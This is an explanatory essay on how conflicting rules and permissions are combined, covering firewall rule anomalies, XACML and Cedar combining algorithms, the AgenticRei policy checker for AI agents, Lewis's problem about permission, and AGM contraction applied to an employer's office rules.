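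A firewall is a device or program that controls which packets, the small units of network traffic, may enter or leave a network. According to *Misconfiguration Management* (2019), most firewalls resolve overlaps between rules by applying the first rule that matches. This is XACML's first-applicable algorithm, and it makes a rule's effect depend on its position in the list.

Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, catalogue what can go wrong in such a list. They define five anomalies within a single firewall, most of which the mail rules can illustrate:

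- *Shadowing*: an earlier rule with the opposite action matches everything that a later rule matches, so the later rule never takes effect. In the order M1, M2, M3, the general permission shadows the ban.
- *Generalization*: a later rule with the opposite action matches everything that an earlier rule matches, and more. In the order M3, M2, M1, the ban generalizes the permission to write to the lawyer.
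- *Correlation*: two rules with opposite actions overlap, but each also matches cases that the other doesn't. R1 and R2 overlap in this way, since neither is more specific than the other.
- *Redundancy*: removing a rule would change no decision. M3 is redundant if it comes after M1.
- *Irrelevance*: a rule concerns traffic that never passes through this firewall, such as mail between two other firms.

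Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing and redundancy as errors, but generalization and correlation only as warnings. People often use generalization deliberately to make an exception, and the order that gives the employer the right result contains two generalizations. Moving M3 down one place, giving M2, M3, M1, turns the exception into a shadowed rule. With correlated rules, neither order is obviously a mistake, and the order of the list determines which rule prevails, though nobody may have considered which one should.

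To find out how common these anomalies are, Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for given security requirements. One exercise had a single firewall and about 40 rules, and the other had a network with three firewalls and about 90 rules. The researchers then used a program to check the rules for anomalies.

| Administrators | One firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
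| Expert | about 8% | about 18% |
| Intermediate | about 13% | about 26% |
| Beginner | about 27% | about 39% |

The percentages are of the total number of rules. Twelve people are too few to give precise rates, and redundant rules, which don't change any decision, were common at every level. Still, even experts produced a fair number of anomalies in lists they had just written for a single set of requirements, whereas in large organizations different people write hundreds of rules over many years.

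The rates may be higher for three firewalls partly because using several firewalls makes new kinds of anomaly possible. One firewall may block traffic that a later one on the same route permits, or pass traffic that a later one blocks. The program warns administrators about anomalies but doesn't correct them, because Al-Shaer and colleagues think the administrator should make the final decision. That seems right, since you can't tell from the rules alone whether someone intended an exception.

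### When a prohibition always wins

Some systems use one fixed algorithm for everybody. In Amazon's Identity and Access Management service (IAM), which controls access to the company's cloud services, an explicit denial overrides any permission. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed, works the same way. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) call its rule a "fixed forbid-overrides-permit default".

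If a ban always overrides a permission, the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. Departments can also add permissions without reading each other's policies, because no new permission can undo an existing ban. This approach is useful when a mistaken Permit would do more harm than a mistaken Deny, as it usually would with confidential data.

The disadvantage is that nobody can make an exception to a ban by adding a permission. M3 has no effect, even though it is newer and more specific than M2. The employer has to rewrite M2 as "deny mail to anyone outside the firm except the lawyer". If the firm's security department wrote M2, the employer may not have the authority to change it.

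Exceptions can also fail when the world changes. OASIS gives the example of a rule that lets everyone in an engineering department except secretaries change source code. The department then merges with another, where secretaries are called administrative assistants. Unless someone updates the rule, the administrative assistants can change the code.

### Votes, consensus and other algorithms

Li and colleagues list several natural ways to combine policies that XACML 2.0 couldn't express. Treating M1, M2 and M3 as three separate policies, two of them permit the mail to the lawyer and one denies it:

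| Method | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak consensus | No policy may contradict another | Conflict |
| Strong consensus | All policies must agree | Conflict |
| Weak majority | More policies on one side than the other | Permit |
| Strong majority | More than half of all policies | Permit |
| Super-majority | More than two thirds must permit, otherwise deny | Deny |

Under weak majority, adding M3 does change the result, because M1 and M2 alone were tied. But the reason is a poor one, since repeating M1 in a third policy would also have broken the tie, and would have allowed mail to every outsider. Voting makes sense when each policy comes from a different authority with an equal say, but it makes little sense for one employer's rules, because an employer who splits an instruction in two doesn't do so to make it count twice.

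XACML lets users define their own algorithms, but Li and colleagues point out that programmers then have to build each new one into every engine. They designed a language called PCL in which users can write an algorithm down, so that an engine which understands PCL can run any of them. It offers two methods:

1. The user fills in a four-by-four table showing how to combine any two decisions. The engine combines the first two policies' decisions, combines the result with the third, and so on.
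2. The user writes conditions on the number of policies that return each decision, such as "more policies permit than deny".

Neither method can replace the other. The first stores only one of four decisions at each step, so it can't keep the count that a majority vote needs. The second doesn't take order into account, so it can't express first-applicable. Both can express deny-overrides, permit-overrides and only-one-applicable. Li and colleagues built PCL into an existing XACML engine, which shows the idea is practical.

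One weakness of XACML's four decisions is that Indeterminate can mean either a conflict between rules or an error, such as a broken directory. An employer would want to resolve the conflict but have a technician fix the directory. *A Simple and Expressive Semantic Framework for Policy Composition in Access Control* (2007) separates conflicts from errors by letting a policy return grant, deny, conflict or unspecified.

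Formal definitions also help ensure that two engines give the same answer. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson argue that the English prose in the XACML standard invites misreading, and they define mathematically how version 3.0 evaluates policies. OASIS makes the pseudocode for the combining algorithms binding and treats the English descriptions as explanation. Joshi and colleagues describe Veriguard, a system that formally verifies a policy before use and then checks each action an AI agent proposes against it.

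### Duties and waivers for AI agents

So far, the software can only allow or block an action. Joshi and colleagues argue that organizations using AI agents need more. For example, an agent that installs software may also have to report it, and someone may have the authority to waive that requirement. Their system, AgenticRei, expresses such rules in the policy language Rei, which has four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations that release an agent from an obligation. Rei also has meta-policies, or rules about rules, which can give one rule priority over another.

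AgenticRei checks an agent's actions in three steps:

1. It intercepts each action, such as using a tool or sending a message to another agent, and records who is doing what to what.
2. A logic engine compares the action with the policy and returns a permission, a prohibition or a default denial. If no rule permits the action, or the engine fails, the result is a default denial.
3. The system blocks the action or lets it go ahead. If it goes ahead, the system tells the agent about any obligation that comes with it.

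The engine runs outside the language model, so a model that misreads a rule still can't perform a forbidden action. The system also logs the policy version in force, so an auditor can later see which rules applied.

In the simplest example, any agent may read public documents and no agent may delete user records. In another, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the head of information security. A third forbids agents to export regulated data, but a permission for agents with approval from a named compliance authority overrides the ban. A fourth forbids agents to read protected health information. The engine has a record of which data types belong to that class, so the ban also covers genetic test results, which the rule doesn't mention. This could help with the merged engineering departments, provided someone specifies in the system that secretaries and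 administrative assistants belong to the same class.

The last example combines these features. A payments agent may not make a high-value payment unless the treasury approves it. An approved payment creates a duty to file a report with the US financial authorities within 15 days, and a dispensation waives this duty if the other party is legally exempt.

The printed version of this policy also shows how hard such rules are to write. Its only permission is for payments with treasury approval, so the engine would block small payments that don't need approval unless another policy permits them. The duty to report is attached to the same permission, which doesn't mention payment size, so approving a small payment would also require a report. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that Rei lacks tools for checking policies in advance.

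They claim that XACML, Cedar and Rego (the language of Open Policy Agent, another widely used engine) cover only permissions and prohibitions, and mostly can't express the constraints in their examples. This is fairer as a claim about built-in features than about results. They concede that someone writing in Rego or Cedar can add a rule that checks whether an earlier duty was fulfilled, though they call this a workaround. A first-applicable list would also reach the right decision in the export example, without a meta-policy, if the permission for approved exports came before the ban. But the list would have no separate record of the priority that a higher authority could control and an auditor could look up.

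XACML uses the term "obligations" for operations that the enforcement point must perform along with a decision, such as writing a log entry. If a deny-biased enforcement point can't carry them out, it must refuse access even when the decision is Permit. An obligation attached to a permission no longer applies if a prohibition overrides that permission. Joshi and colleagues object that XACML doesn't track obligations over time, which matters for obligations with deadlines, such as submitting a report within 15 days.

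AgenticRei tracks obligations but can't make an agent fulfil them. It can reliably stop a payment, but when an agent must submit a report, it can only record the deadline and alert someone if the agent misses it. It has also been tested only as a prototype so far, taking less than 10 milliseconds per decision on a single machine. The prototype only simulates credential checks, and Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to the software that runs production agents.

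The office rules would only partly fit this design. R4 fits, because the duty to copy the lawyer could accompany the permission to open a file. R2 is an ordinary prohibition on replying. But R1 and R3 create duties when a client writes, and a client's letter isn't an action by the assistant that the system could intercept. In the published examples, duties arise only from actions that the system has permitted. If the employer entered the rules in that form, the system would block a same-day reply to a letter about a contract without registering the duty to send one, so it wouldn't detect the conflict.

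## What does a permission change after a series of commands?

In an access-control policy, a new permission is one more rule, and the combining algorithm determines its effect. People who give each other orders have no such algorithm. Suppose your employer has told you to work every day and says on Thursday, "You may take tomorrow off." You know roughly what has changed, although the employer didn't mention any earlier order. The philosopher David Lewis looked for a general principle that would explain how people know this and didn't find one.

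### Lewis's game

*A Problem about Permission* (Lewis 1975) describes a game with three players: a commander (the "Master"), a worker (the "Slave") and an onlooker (the "Kibitzer"). At each moment, a possible world is accessible if it shares everything that has happened so far, so that it could still come about. A world is permissible if the commands and permissions given so far allow its course of events. The permissible worlds together form the sphere of permissibility, and the worker tries to keep the actual world inside it.

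The players use two special kinds of sentence:

- !φ, an imperative, is true if φ holds in every world that is both accessible and permissible.
- ¡φ, a permissive sentence, is true if φ holds in at least one such world.

At the start, every world is permissible. If the commander says one of these sentences to the worker and it would otherwise be false, the sphere changes to make it true, if any change can. When anybody else says it, the sphere stays the same and the sentence is true or false. So the commander can create a duty by telling the worker "The worker carries rocks all day", and the onlooker can report that duty by repeating the sentence. Lewis tells readers who dislike calling commands true or false to substitute other words.

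When a commander tells the worker that something is permissible, it becomes permissible. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, finds the same pattern in much of ordinary conversation. He contrasts it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls doesn't turn them into the four that the rules require.

### Why commands are easy

Let P be the old sphere and [φ] the set of worlds in which φ is true. After the command !φ, the new sphere is the intersection P ∩ [φ]. The worlds where φ is false must be removed. There is no reason to remove any others, because the commander ordered nothing else, or to add any, because the commander permitted nothing.

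If the commander only gave commands, the players wouldn't need a sphere. The worker could keep a list and try to obey everything on it, and the commander could cancel a command by striking it off. But a permission may partly undo several commands without cancelling any completely, and Lewis thinks a list is too inflexible for that.

Intersection gives the wrong result when the commander orders something impermissible. Suppose the commander orders the worker at dawn to carry rocks all day, then at noon orders a lighter task for the afternoon. No accessible world complies with both orders, so intersection leaves no permissible course of action. Every imperative is then trivially true, which is another case of deontic explosion.

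Lewis blames the commander, who should first have permitted the lighter task and then ordered it. The players could agree to treat every such command as if a tacit permission came before it, but Lewis considers this unnecessary, since the commander can already get the same result in two steps. Either way, the commander's change of mind involves a permission even when it is phrased as an order, so the difficulty with permissions affects new orders too.

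### Why permissions are hard

A command intersects P with [φ], but the permission ¡φ doesn't produce the union P ∪ [φ], which would add every world where φ is true. In Lewis's example, a commander has ordered a worker to carry rocks every day of the week and never to drink the commander's wine. On Thursday the commander says that the worker may do no work on Friday. Union would add every world in which the worker does no work on Friday, including those in which the worker also skips Saturday or drinks the wine, which the commander presumably didn't permit.

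Lewis thinks the union still sets the right limits on the new sphere. The new sphere should keep all the old worlds, since the commander has forbidden nothing new. Any worlds it adds should be ones where the worker takes Friday off, and at least one of them should still be accessible. The problem is deciding which worlds to add, and Lewis considers five answers.

One proposal is that a permission adds as few worlds as possible to those already permitted. But this would add only a single world, and any realistic holiday leaves the worker some choice. Even a worker who had to spend Friday in prayer could choose when to take a breath.

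Another proposal is to add the worlds most similar to those that were already permissible. But the worker was supposed to carry rocks on Friday, so the most similar holiday might be one spent lifting weights in a gymnasium. Lewis concedes that a different standard of similarity could avoid this result, but finding the right standard is the original problem again. Yablo (2011), in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, concludes more generally that a permission should completely cancel the commands it overrides. Here the cancelled order to carry rocks still affects how the worker may spend the holiday.

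The next answer adds the worlds that were closest to being permissible. Skipping Friday and Saturday was worse than skipping Friday alone, so only the shorter holiday becomes permissible. Lewis finds this promising because a worker who can't comply fully could use the same ranking to find the second-best option, a connection he credits to Robert Stalnaker. But he objects that we would then need to know how each command and permission changes the ranking. Yablo adds a case in which somebody forbids eating animals and then permits eating lobster. Nibbling a lobster was less bad than eating a whole one, so under this answer only nibbling seems to become permissible.

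We could instead look at the commander's purposes, which require hard work and untouched wine, so those worlds remain forbidden. Lewis replies that a worker who knows the purposes doesn't need commands, and one who doesn't know them can't work out what the permission covers. He finds it hard to believe that the game works only when the worker knows just enough. This is his least convincing reply, since many office assistants know that their employer values prompt service and confidentiality but still need to be told which letters to answer.

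### Striking requirements off a list

The last answer is the most practical. Write down a list of requirements that together define the sphere, strike out those that conflict with the permission, and keep the rest. The list needn't match the commands that the commander actually gave. Unfortunately, different lists can define exactly the same sphere and give different results:

| List | Conflict with taking Friday off | Result of striking it out |
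|---|---|---|
| Day by day: carry rocks all day on Sunday, on Monday and so on; never drink the wine | The Friday requirement | The worker may take only Friday off |
| By half-days: carry rocks every morning; carry rocks every afternoon; never drink the wine | Both work requirements | The worker may take Saturday off too |
| Rocks or wine: for each day, carry rocks all day or drink the wine; never drink the wine | The Friday requirement and the wine ban, but only jointly | Depends on which one goes |

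All three lists allow only worlds in which the worker carries rocks every day and never drinks the wine. With the rocks-or-wine list, removing the Friday requirement gives the right holiday, but removing the wine ban lets the worker drink on both Friday and Saturday, because drinking satisfies every remaining requirement.

Yablo points out that we can use the commands as the commander gave them only for the first permission. After that, the original commands no longer define the sphere, because they leave out what the earlier permission changed. Even for the first permission, the result can depend on how the commands happen to be worded, as it did when the employer merged R1 and R3 and then cancelled the duty to reply.

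Sometimes the right result is unclear even when everybody agrees on the list. Lewis takes an example from Thomas Cornides, who defended a version of the list method. A child receives two commands and then a permission:

1. You play only if you do your homework.
2. You watch television only if you play.
3. You may watch television and not do your homework.

Each command alone is compatible with the permission, but together they rule it out. Watching television would require playing, which would require homework. The child can now ask whether it is permissible to watch television without doing homework if the child also doesn't play. The answer depends on which command gives way:

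| Command dropped | Television and play, no homework | Television, no play, no homework |
|---|---|---|
| The first | permissible | impermissible |
| The second | impermissible | permissible |
| Both | permissible | permissible |

Lewis thinks the answer might stay unclear even if we knew everything relevant about the family and its reasons for having the rules. If so, no principle can settle every case and also be clearly correct in all of them. A principle should still get the Friday holiday right, because everyone knows the answer in that case.

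### Ranking the impermissible worlds

In work published in 2000, Robert van Rooij developed the idea that a permission adds to the permissible worlds only the least bad of those in which somebody uses it. To apply this to the holiday, suppose one world is worse than another if it breaks every requirement the other breaks and at least one more. With the day-by-day list, taking only Friday off breaks one requirement, taking Saturday off as well breaks two, and spending Friday in the wine cellar also breaks two. So only the sober one-day holiday becomes permissible, and the worker can spend it at the beach or in the gymnasium.

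This ranking also avoids Yablo's objection about the lobster, because nibbling and eating the whole animal break the same single rule. But it depends on the list as much as striking out does. With the half-day list, a worker who takes Friday off has already broken both work requirements, so skipping Saturday breaks no further requirement and becomes permissible too. The ranking must therefore come from something other than the sphere, and it must also change as instructions accumulate.

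Belzer (1984), in *Reasoning and Change in a Language Game for Imperative and Permission Sentences*, starts from another weakness of Lewis's game, which can't handle contrary-to-duty commands. Suppose the commander orders the worker to carry rocks on Friday and adds, "If you don't, apologize on Saturday." Every world in which the worker doesn't carry rocks on Friday is already impermissible, so the second command removes nothing from the sphere. If the worker then stays in bed on Friday, the game has no record of a duty to apologize.

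Belzer revises the game to allow for such commands and then defines when one command is defeasible relative to another. He uses this relation to solve the problem about permission. The permission to take Friday off must override the order to work that day but leave the orders about Saturday and the wine in force. This is easy if the orders are separate, but harder if there is a single order to work all week, which must first be divided into days.

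*A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) ranks explicit permissions above obligations and contracts the set of obligations only when the two are inconsistent.

### Asking why a world was impermissible

Yablo tries to fix the list method by ruling out bad lists. He calls a list reasonable if striking out the requirements that conflict with the permission adds some worlds where the permitted thing happens, and no other worlds. The half-day list fails because striking out both work requirements would let the worker skip Saturday even after working on Friday. The rocks-or-wine list also fails because none of its requirements conflicts with the holiday by itself, so this version of the method strikes out nothing and the holiday stays impermissible.

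Yablo proves that every reasonable list amounts to two commands, one forbidding exactly what the commander now permits and one that remains afterwards. For the holiday, the first is "work on Friday". The second could be either "work on the other days and leave the wine alone" or "if you work on Friday, work on the other days and leave the wine alone". Either one gives the original sphere when combined with "work on Friday". But the conditional version places no restrictions on a worker who takes Friday off, so it brings back the union that Lewis rejected.

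To choose between them, Yablo asks why each world was impermissible. After permission to do φ, a world remains impermissible if there was a reason against it that could have held even if the worker had not done φ. This gives the expected results for the holiday:

- The worker takes only Friday off. The only reason against this was the failure to work on Friday, so it becomes permissible.
- The worker takes Friday and Saturday off. The failure to work on Saturday could have happened even if the worker had worked on Friday, so this remains impermissible.
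- The worker takes Friday off and drinks the wine. The worker could have drunk the wine on a working day too, so this also remains impermissible.

The rule needs no ranking and doesn't favour weightlifting. But it needs a way to identify reasons, which a set of permissible worlds alone doesn't provide. *Permission and possible worlds* (2014) goes further, arguing that no possible-worlds account of the truth conditions of permission statements can be correct if those statements are to guide action.

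Cornides's example is a problem for Yablo's rule if breaking either command counts as a reason for a world to be impermissible. Suppose the child watches television without playing or doing homework. Watching without playing breaks a command, and the child could have done that even with the homework done, so this world stays impermissible. Suppose instead that the child watches and plays but does no homework. Playing without doing homework breaks the other command, and the child could have done that with the television off, so this world stays impermissible too. The permission then has no effect, although the parent explicitly said that the child may watch television without doing homework. Lewis was unsure which way of using this permission was allowed, but presumably at least one is.

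Yablo also discusses permissions that have no effect in Lewis's game. Suppose the commander orders the worker to work all week, then says that the worker may go to the beach on their birthday. If the birthday might be months away, some permissible worlds already include the trip, so the permission changes nothing under Lewis's rules. But we would normally take the commander to be making an exception in case the birthday falls this week. Yablo can get this result by applying his rule even when the permitted act wasn't strictly forbidden. An employer's standing rules would often need such exceptions, because nobody knows in advance when their conditions will hold.

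### Backtracking

Parsons (2013), in *Permissives and Epistemic Modals*, denies that a permission enlarges the sphere of permissibility. On his view, permission to take Friday off contradicts the order to work every day. The speakers then repair the conversation by going back to a point before the conflict and adding the permission there.

This cancels the whole order to work, so Parsons has to explain why the worker must still come in on Saturday. He says the worker can infer it from what the commander didn't say. A commander who wanted to give the worker the whole week off could easily have said so, so mentioning only Friday suggests that the other days are unchanged.

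That seems a fair description of how people understand a day off. The ban on wine is less straightforward. If the commander issued it before the order to work, going back to just before that order leaves the ban in place. If the ban came later, going back removes it too, and the worker has to infer that it still applies.

Parsons accepts that there is no general procedure for choosing how far to go back. In his example, two detectives agree that A's alibi is sound, then that B's is, and then that A or B committed the murder. Going back one step would discard only B's alibi, just because they discussed it second, when they should reconsider both. His account explains how people recover from a contradiction but doesn't give the worker a rule to apply, and he thinks Lewis was wrong to expect one.

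### Who is speaking?

Svoboda's *A Lewisian Taxonomy for Deontic Logic* (2018) uses the game to classify deontic logics. He calls the players the Prescriber, the Doer and the Kibitzer, and divides the field into six areas according to which player's language a logic studies, whether the game is static or changing, and the study's purpose.

The classification conflicts with an old assumption that one logic can cover both orders and reports about orders. Svoboda points out that "If you should do p, then you should do q" makes sense as a report, while "If do p then do q!" makes no sense as an order. By his criteria, a static logic of the onlooker's language can describe what the worker may do before or after Thursday. It doesn't have to explain how the commander's sentence changed the worker's permissions, which is the only part of the Friday holiday example that Lewis found difficult.

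Lewis notes that the commander may also use permission sentences as reminders, without intending to change the sphere of permissibility. If an employer says, "You may leave early on Fridays," and the assistant has no record of this permission, the employer may be granting a new one or reminding the assistant of an old one. Either way, the assistant may leave early this Friday, but only a reminder means that the record was already wrong.

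## How much must go when one rule is cancelled?

On Wednesday the employer cancelled the duty to copy the lawyer whenever a client writes. That duty follows only from combining R3 (if a client writes, open a file) with R4 (if a file is to be opened, copy the lawyer), and the employer didn't say which rule to change.

We treat the rules as ordinary conditionals to keep the logic simple. R3 is c → f, R4 is f → l, and the employer has cancelled c → l. Alchourrón and Makinson define a remainder as a part of the code that doesn't imply the cancelled rule, but would if any one of the missing rules were put back. The office rules have two remainders, {R1, R2, R3} and {R1, R2, R4}. Dropping both R3 and R4 would also stop the code from implying c → l, but it removes more than necessary.

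There is only one remainder if every group of rules that implies the cancelled rule has a member that implies it on its own. R3 and R4 imply c → l only together, so there are two remainders.

Striking out only the rule itself is a weaker operation. Suppose the employer had also issued the rule "if a client writes, copy the lawyer". Striking it out would leave the duty in place, because R3 and R4 would still imply it. Alchourrón and Makinson point out that legislators who amend a law sometimes don't make clear which kind of deletion they intend.

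In a chapter of Hilpinen's *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (1981), Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin use the term "logical indeterminacy of the system" for cases where a cancellation has several possible results. They also notice that, oddly, cancelling one consequence of a contradictory code can require removing a rule that nobody mentioned. On Tuesday, when a client writes about a contract, R1 and R2 contradict each other and so imply that the assistant must shred the client's papers. If the employer cancels that absurd duty, R1 or R2 must be removed too.

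### One new law, three possible codes

Adding a rule can cause the same difficulty. In an example from Maranhão and colleagues, a code says that Brasilia is the capital of Brazil and that the federal administration must be located in the capital. A new law then says that the administration must be located in Rio de Janeiro. The new law contradicts neither old rule alone, but it contradicts what they jointly imply. There are three possible results:

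- Brasilia remains the capital, and the administration no longer has to be there. A budget that pays the capital for housing federal offices would then make little sense.
- The administration must still be in the capital, and Brasilia loses that status. Nothing names Rio as the new capital, but naming any other city would cause a contradiction.
- Both old rules go, and Brazil has no defined capital.

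The principle that later rules prevail gives the new law priority over the implied duty to be in Brasilia, but it doesn't determine which of the two explicit rules to remove.

Guarinoni (2006), in *Derogación y después*, objects that such indeterminacy often disappears once we look at what the legislator enacts. An implied rule has no article number, so the legislator can remove it only by enacting something incompatible with it. Suppose a code makes two acts obligatory and therefore permits both, and the legislator wants to end this double permission. The legislator must forbid the first act, the second or both, and each choice determines which obligations go. Bulygin replies that having three options is itself the indeterminacy. Guarinoni answers that the indeterminacy at issue was supposed to remain even after the legislator chose.

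He also thinks some supposed conflicts aren't real. In Bulygin's example, university rules allow fourth-year students to sit exams in Philosophy of Law and in Private International Law. A new rule forbids anyone to sit both in the same session. Bulygin concludes that one of the old rules must go, but they can all stay, because permission to do each of two things isn't permission to do them together. Similarly, you may drive and you may drink a bottle of vodka, but you may not combine them.

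Guarinoni seems right about these cases, but the capital-city law is fully stated and still leaves the status of Brasilia open. More usefully, he suggests that logic should allow partial derogation, because legislators often repeal a rule only for certain cases. The employer could replace R4 with "if a file is to be opened and no client has written, copy the lawyer". This ends the unwanted duty and keeps R4 for other files. Neither remainder includes that option, because it requires rewriting a rule, not just deleting one.

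### How far a ranking helps

Alchourrón and Makinson choose between remainders by using the ranks of rules to compare whole sets. They treat a set as no more secure than its most exposed members. A set C is at least as exposed as a set B if, for every rule in B, C contains that rule or one ranked below it. C is strictly more exposed if, for every rule in B, C contains a rule ranked below it.

Suppose the employer has ranked only R4 below R3. Then {R1, R2, R4} is at least as exposed as {R1, R2, R3}, but not the reverse, which favours keeping R3. To make the preference strict, the employer must also rank R4 below R1 and R2, which the existing ranking allows. In general, you can extend a ranking to favour a remainder strictly if and only if that remainder isn't already at least as exposed as any of its rivals.

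This lets a judge compare rules two at a time, as cases require, instead of choosing between whole codes. Sometimes the judge doesn't need to choose, because every remainder leads to the same verdict. When a client writes, both office remainders require a reply and neither requires a copy to the lawyer, so the assistant only needs to know whether to open a file.

But even a complete ranking can fail. Suppose the order from lowest to highest is R1, R4, R3, R2. Both remainders contain R1, the lowest rule, so each is at least as exposed as the other. The test therefore ends in a tie, even though R3 ranks above R4 and R1 has nothing to do with copying the lawyer. Alchourrón and Makinson acknowledge this problem with a similar abstract example.

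A natural repair is to compare only the rules that produce the unwanted duty, which Sven Ove Hansson's kernel contraction makes possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defines a kernel as a minimal set that implies the item to be removed. An incision function selects at least one member of each kernel, and the contraction removes everything selected. The only kernel for c → l is {R3, R4}. If the incision function selects the lowest-ranked member, the contraction removes R4, regardless of R1's rank.

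Kernel contraction can remove too much when kernels overlap. Suppose the employer adds R5, "if a file is to be opened, copy the lawyer and the accountant", and ranks R4 below R3 and R3 below R5. The kernels are {R3, R4} and {R3, R5}. Selecting the lowest-ranked rule from each kernel removes both R4 and R3, although removing R3 alone would be enough.

### The AGM postulates

Alchourrón and Makinson's work on legal codes led to a more general theory when Peter Gärdenfors joined them. AGM theory, named after the three, is mostly about beliefs, but we can try it on the office rules. It works on a closure K, which already contains everything that it implies. K + p is the result of adding p to K along with everything that then follows, and K ÷ p is the result of removing p. The theory places six basic requirements on removal:

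| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result contains everything it implies. |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p | p no longer follows, unless it is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | Removing p adds nothing. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Removing something that didn't follow changes nothing. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Logically equivalent wordings of what is to go give the same result. |
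| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Putting p back restores everything. |

The postulates limit the result but don't determine it. Partial meet contraction is a method for reaching one:

1. Find the remainders of K, the largest subsets of K that don't imply p. The set of remainders is written K ⊥ p.
2. Use a selection function, γ, to pick the best one or more of them.
3. Keep what the selected remainders have in common: K ÷ p = ⋂γ(K ⊥ p).

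If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders and K stays as it is. By the main theorem, an operation on K satisfies the six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. Anyone who accepts the postulates must therefore use this method or something equivalent, but may choose any selection function.

The choice matters a great deal. If we use only the letters c, k, r, f and l, the closure of the office rules has eight remainders for c → l. Each remainder allows one kind of case in which a client writes and nobody copies the lawyer, which the rules previously excluded. There are eight kinds because such a case can involve a contract or not, a same-day reply or not, and a file or not.

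The sensible choices are cases that break only one of the original rules. If the assistant replies and opens a file, and the letter isn't about a contract, only R4 is broken. Selecting the remainder for that case keeps R1, R2 and R3 in full. It also keeps "if a file is to be opened and no client has written, copy the lawyer", which is Guarinoni's kind of partial repeal. Contracting the closure can therefore keep weaker versions of a rule that contracting the base would remove completely.

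Full meet contraction selects every remainder and keeps only what they share. This weakens R1 to "if a client writes and you copy the lawyer, reply that day". An employer who cancelled the rule to send the lawyer less mail would also end the duty to answer clients whenever the lawyer gets no copy.

At the other extreme, maxichoice contraction always selects a single remainder. If the language also has a letter for rain, each remainder implies either that it rains whenever a client writes and the lawyer gets no copy, or that it never rains in those cases. Lewis faced the same problem with permissions that add only one world to the sphere of permissibility.

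A better-behaved selection function always picks the best remainders according to a transitive ranking. This gives two further postulates:

- Conjunctive overlap, (K ÷ p) ∩ (K ÷ q) ⊆ K ÷ (p ∧ q): whatever survives removing p and also survives removing q survives removing "p and q".
- Conjunctive inclusion, if p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q), then K ÷ (p ∧ q) ⊆ K ÷ p: if removing "p and q" costs you p, then whatever survives that removal also survives removing p alone.

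### From cancelling to replacing

Revision, written K \* p, adds p and keeps the result consistent. The Levi identity defines it as removing the negation of p and then adding p:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In the capital-city example, you first remove the implied rule that the administration must not be in Rio, which is the only difficult step, and then add the new law.

If the contraction is partial meet, the revision satisfies six postulates, and every operation that satisfies them can be defined in this way:

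- Closure: K \* p = Cn(K \* p).
- Success: p ∈ K \* p.
- Inclusion: K \* p ⊆ K + p.
- Vacuity: if ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p.
- Consistency: K \* p is consistent if p is.
- Extensionality: if p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K \* p = K \* q.

The success postulate requires that the newest item always take priority. For beliefs, this is the most controversial of these postulates, because people may reasonably reject what they hear. It is more plausible for instructions from someone with the authority to change them.

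The office rules show a limit of treating rules as plain conditionals. If the employer says "if a client writes, do not copy the lawyer", the new conditional c → ¬l doesn't contradict the existing c → l. Together they imply that no client writes. By vacuity, the assistant must then keep both.

### Does restoring a rule restore everything?

Suppose the employer says on Thursday that the assistant must copy the lawyer after all when a client writes. Recovery requires both R3 and R4 to return in full, whichever of them the assistant gave up on Wednesday. They can return because the contracted closure must retain the conditional "if p, then q" for every item q that was in K.

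For R4, that conditional is (c → l) → (f → l). It simplifies to "if a file is to be opened and no client has written, copy the lawyer", which an employer might well want to keep. For R3, it simplifies to "if a client writes and you copy the lawyer, open a file", which few employers would think of. If c → l is added back, these two conditionals restore R4 and R3.

That is the right result if the employer only wants to undo Wednesday's cancellation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which someone loses the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket, then regains it, and seems to end up where she started.

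Other cases count against Recovery. You read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel, and so stop believing that she had a child. Later a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Recovery then requires you to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although your only evidence for this was the novel.

The same can happen with instructions. An employer says, "If a client writes, send the lawyer a copy by courier", and later cancels the requirement to copy the lawyer when a client writes. Recovery requires the assistant to retain "if a client writes and you copy the lawyer, use a courier". Months later the employer says, "If a client writes, copy the lawyer by email." The assistant must now send copies by both email and courier.

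A defender of Recovery can reply that these examples depend on why somebody held a belief or gave an order, which a closure doesn't record. A second, formal defence is that on closures, Recovery follows from core-retainment, which lets a contraction drop an item only if that item helps some part of K to imply p. Core-retainment seems to be a modest ban on unnecessary losses, so anyone who rejects Recovery must allow some losses that seem unnecessary.

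Severe withdrawal, which Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied, avoids Recovery but has a worse defect. Given any two items that aren't logical truths, at least one of them is lost when the other is removed. An employer with unrelated rules about parking and holidays could therefore cancel at most one of them without losing the other. The Encyclopedia describes finding a plausible contraction for closures that doesn't satisfy Recovery as an open problem.

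Working on the base avoids the problem more simply. If the courier rule goes, nothing derived from it remains, so the later email instruction doesn't bring it back. Partial meet contraction also works on bases, where Recovery generally fails and a postulate called Relevance limits losses instead. Relevance permits removing a rule only if some set between the contracted base and the original one doesn't imply p but would with that rule added. The example with R5 fails this test because it removes R4 needlessly. Every partial meet contraction of a base is a kernel contraction, but the example shows the reverse is false.

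The base method has a drawback too, because it can remove a duty that the employer never mentioned. If the assistant drops R4 on Wednesday and the employer restores c → l on Thursday, the assistant will no longer copy the lawyer on files opened for other reasons. An assistant that kept Tuesday's list could restore that duty, provided it knew the employer wanted to undo the cancellation and not to issue a new order.

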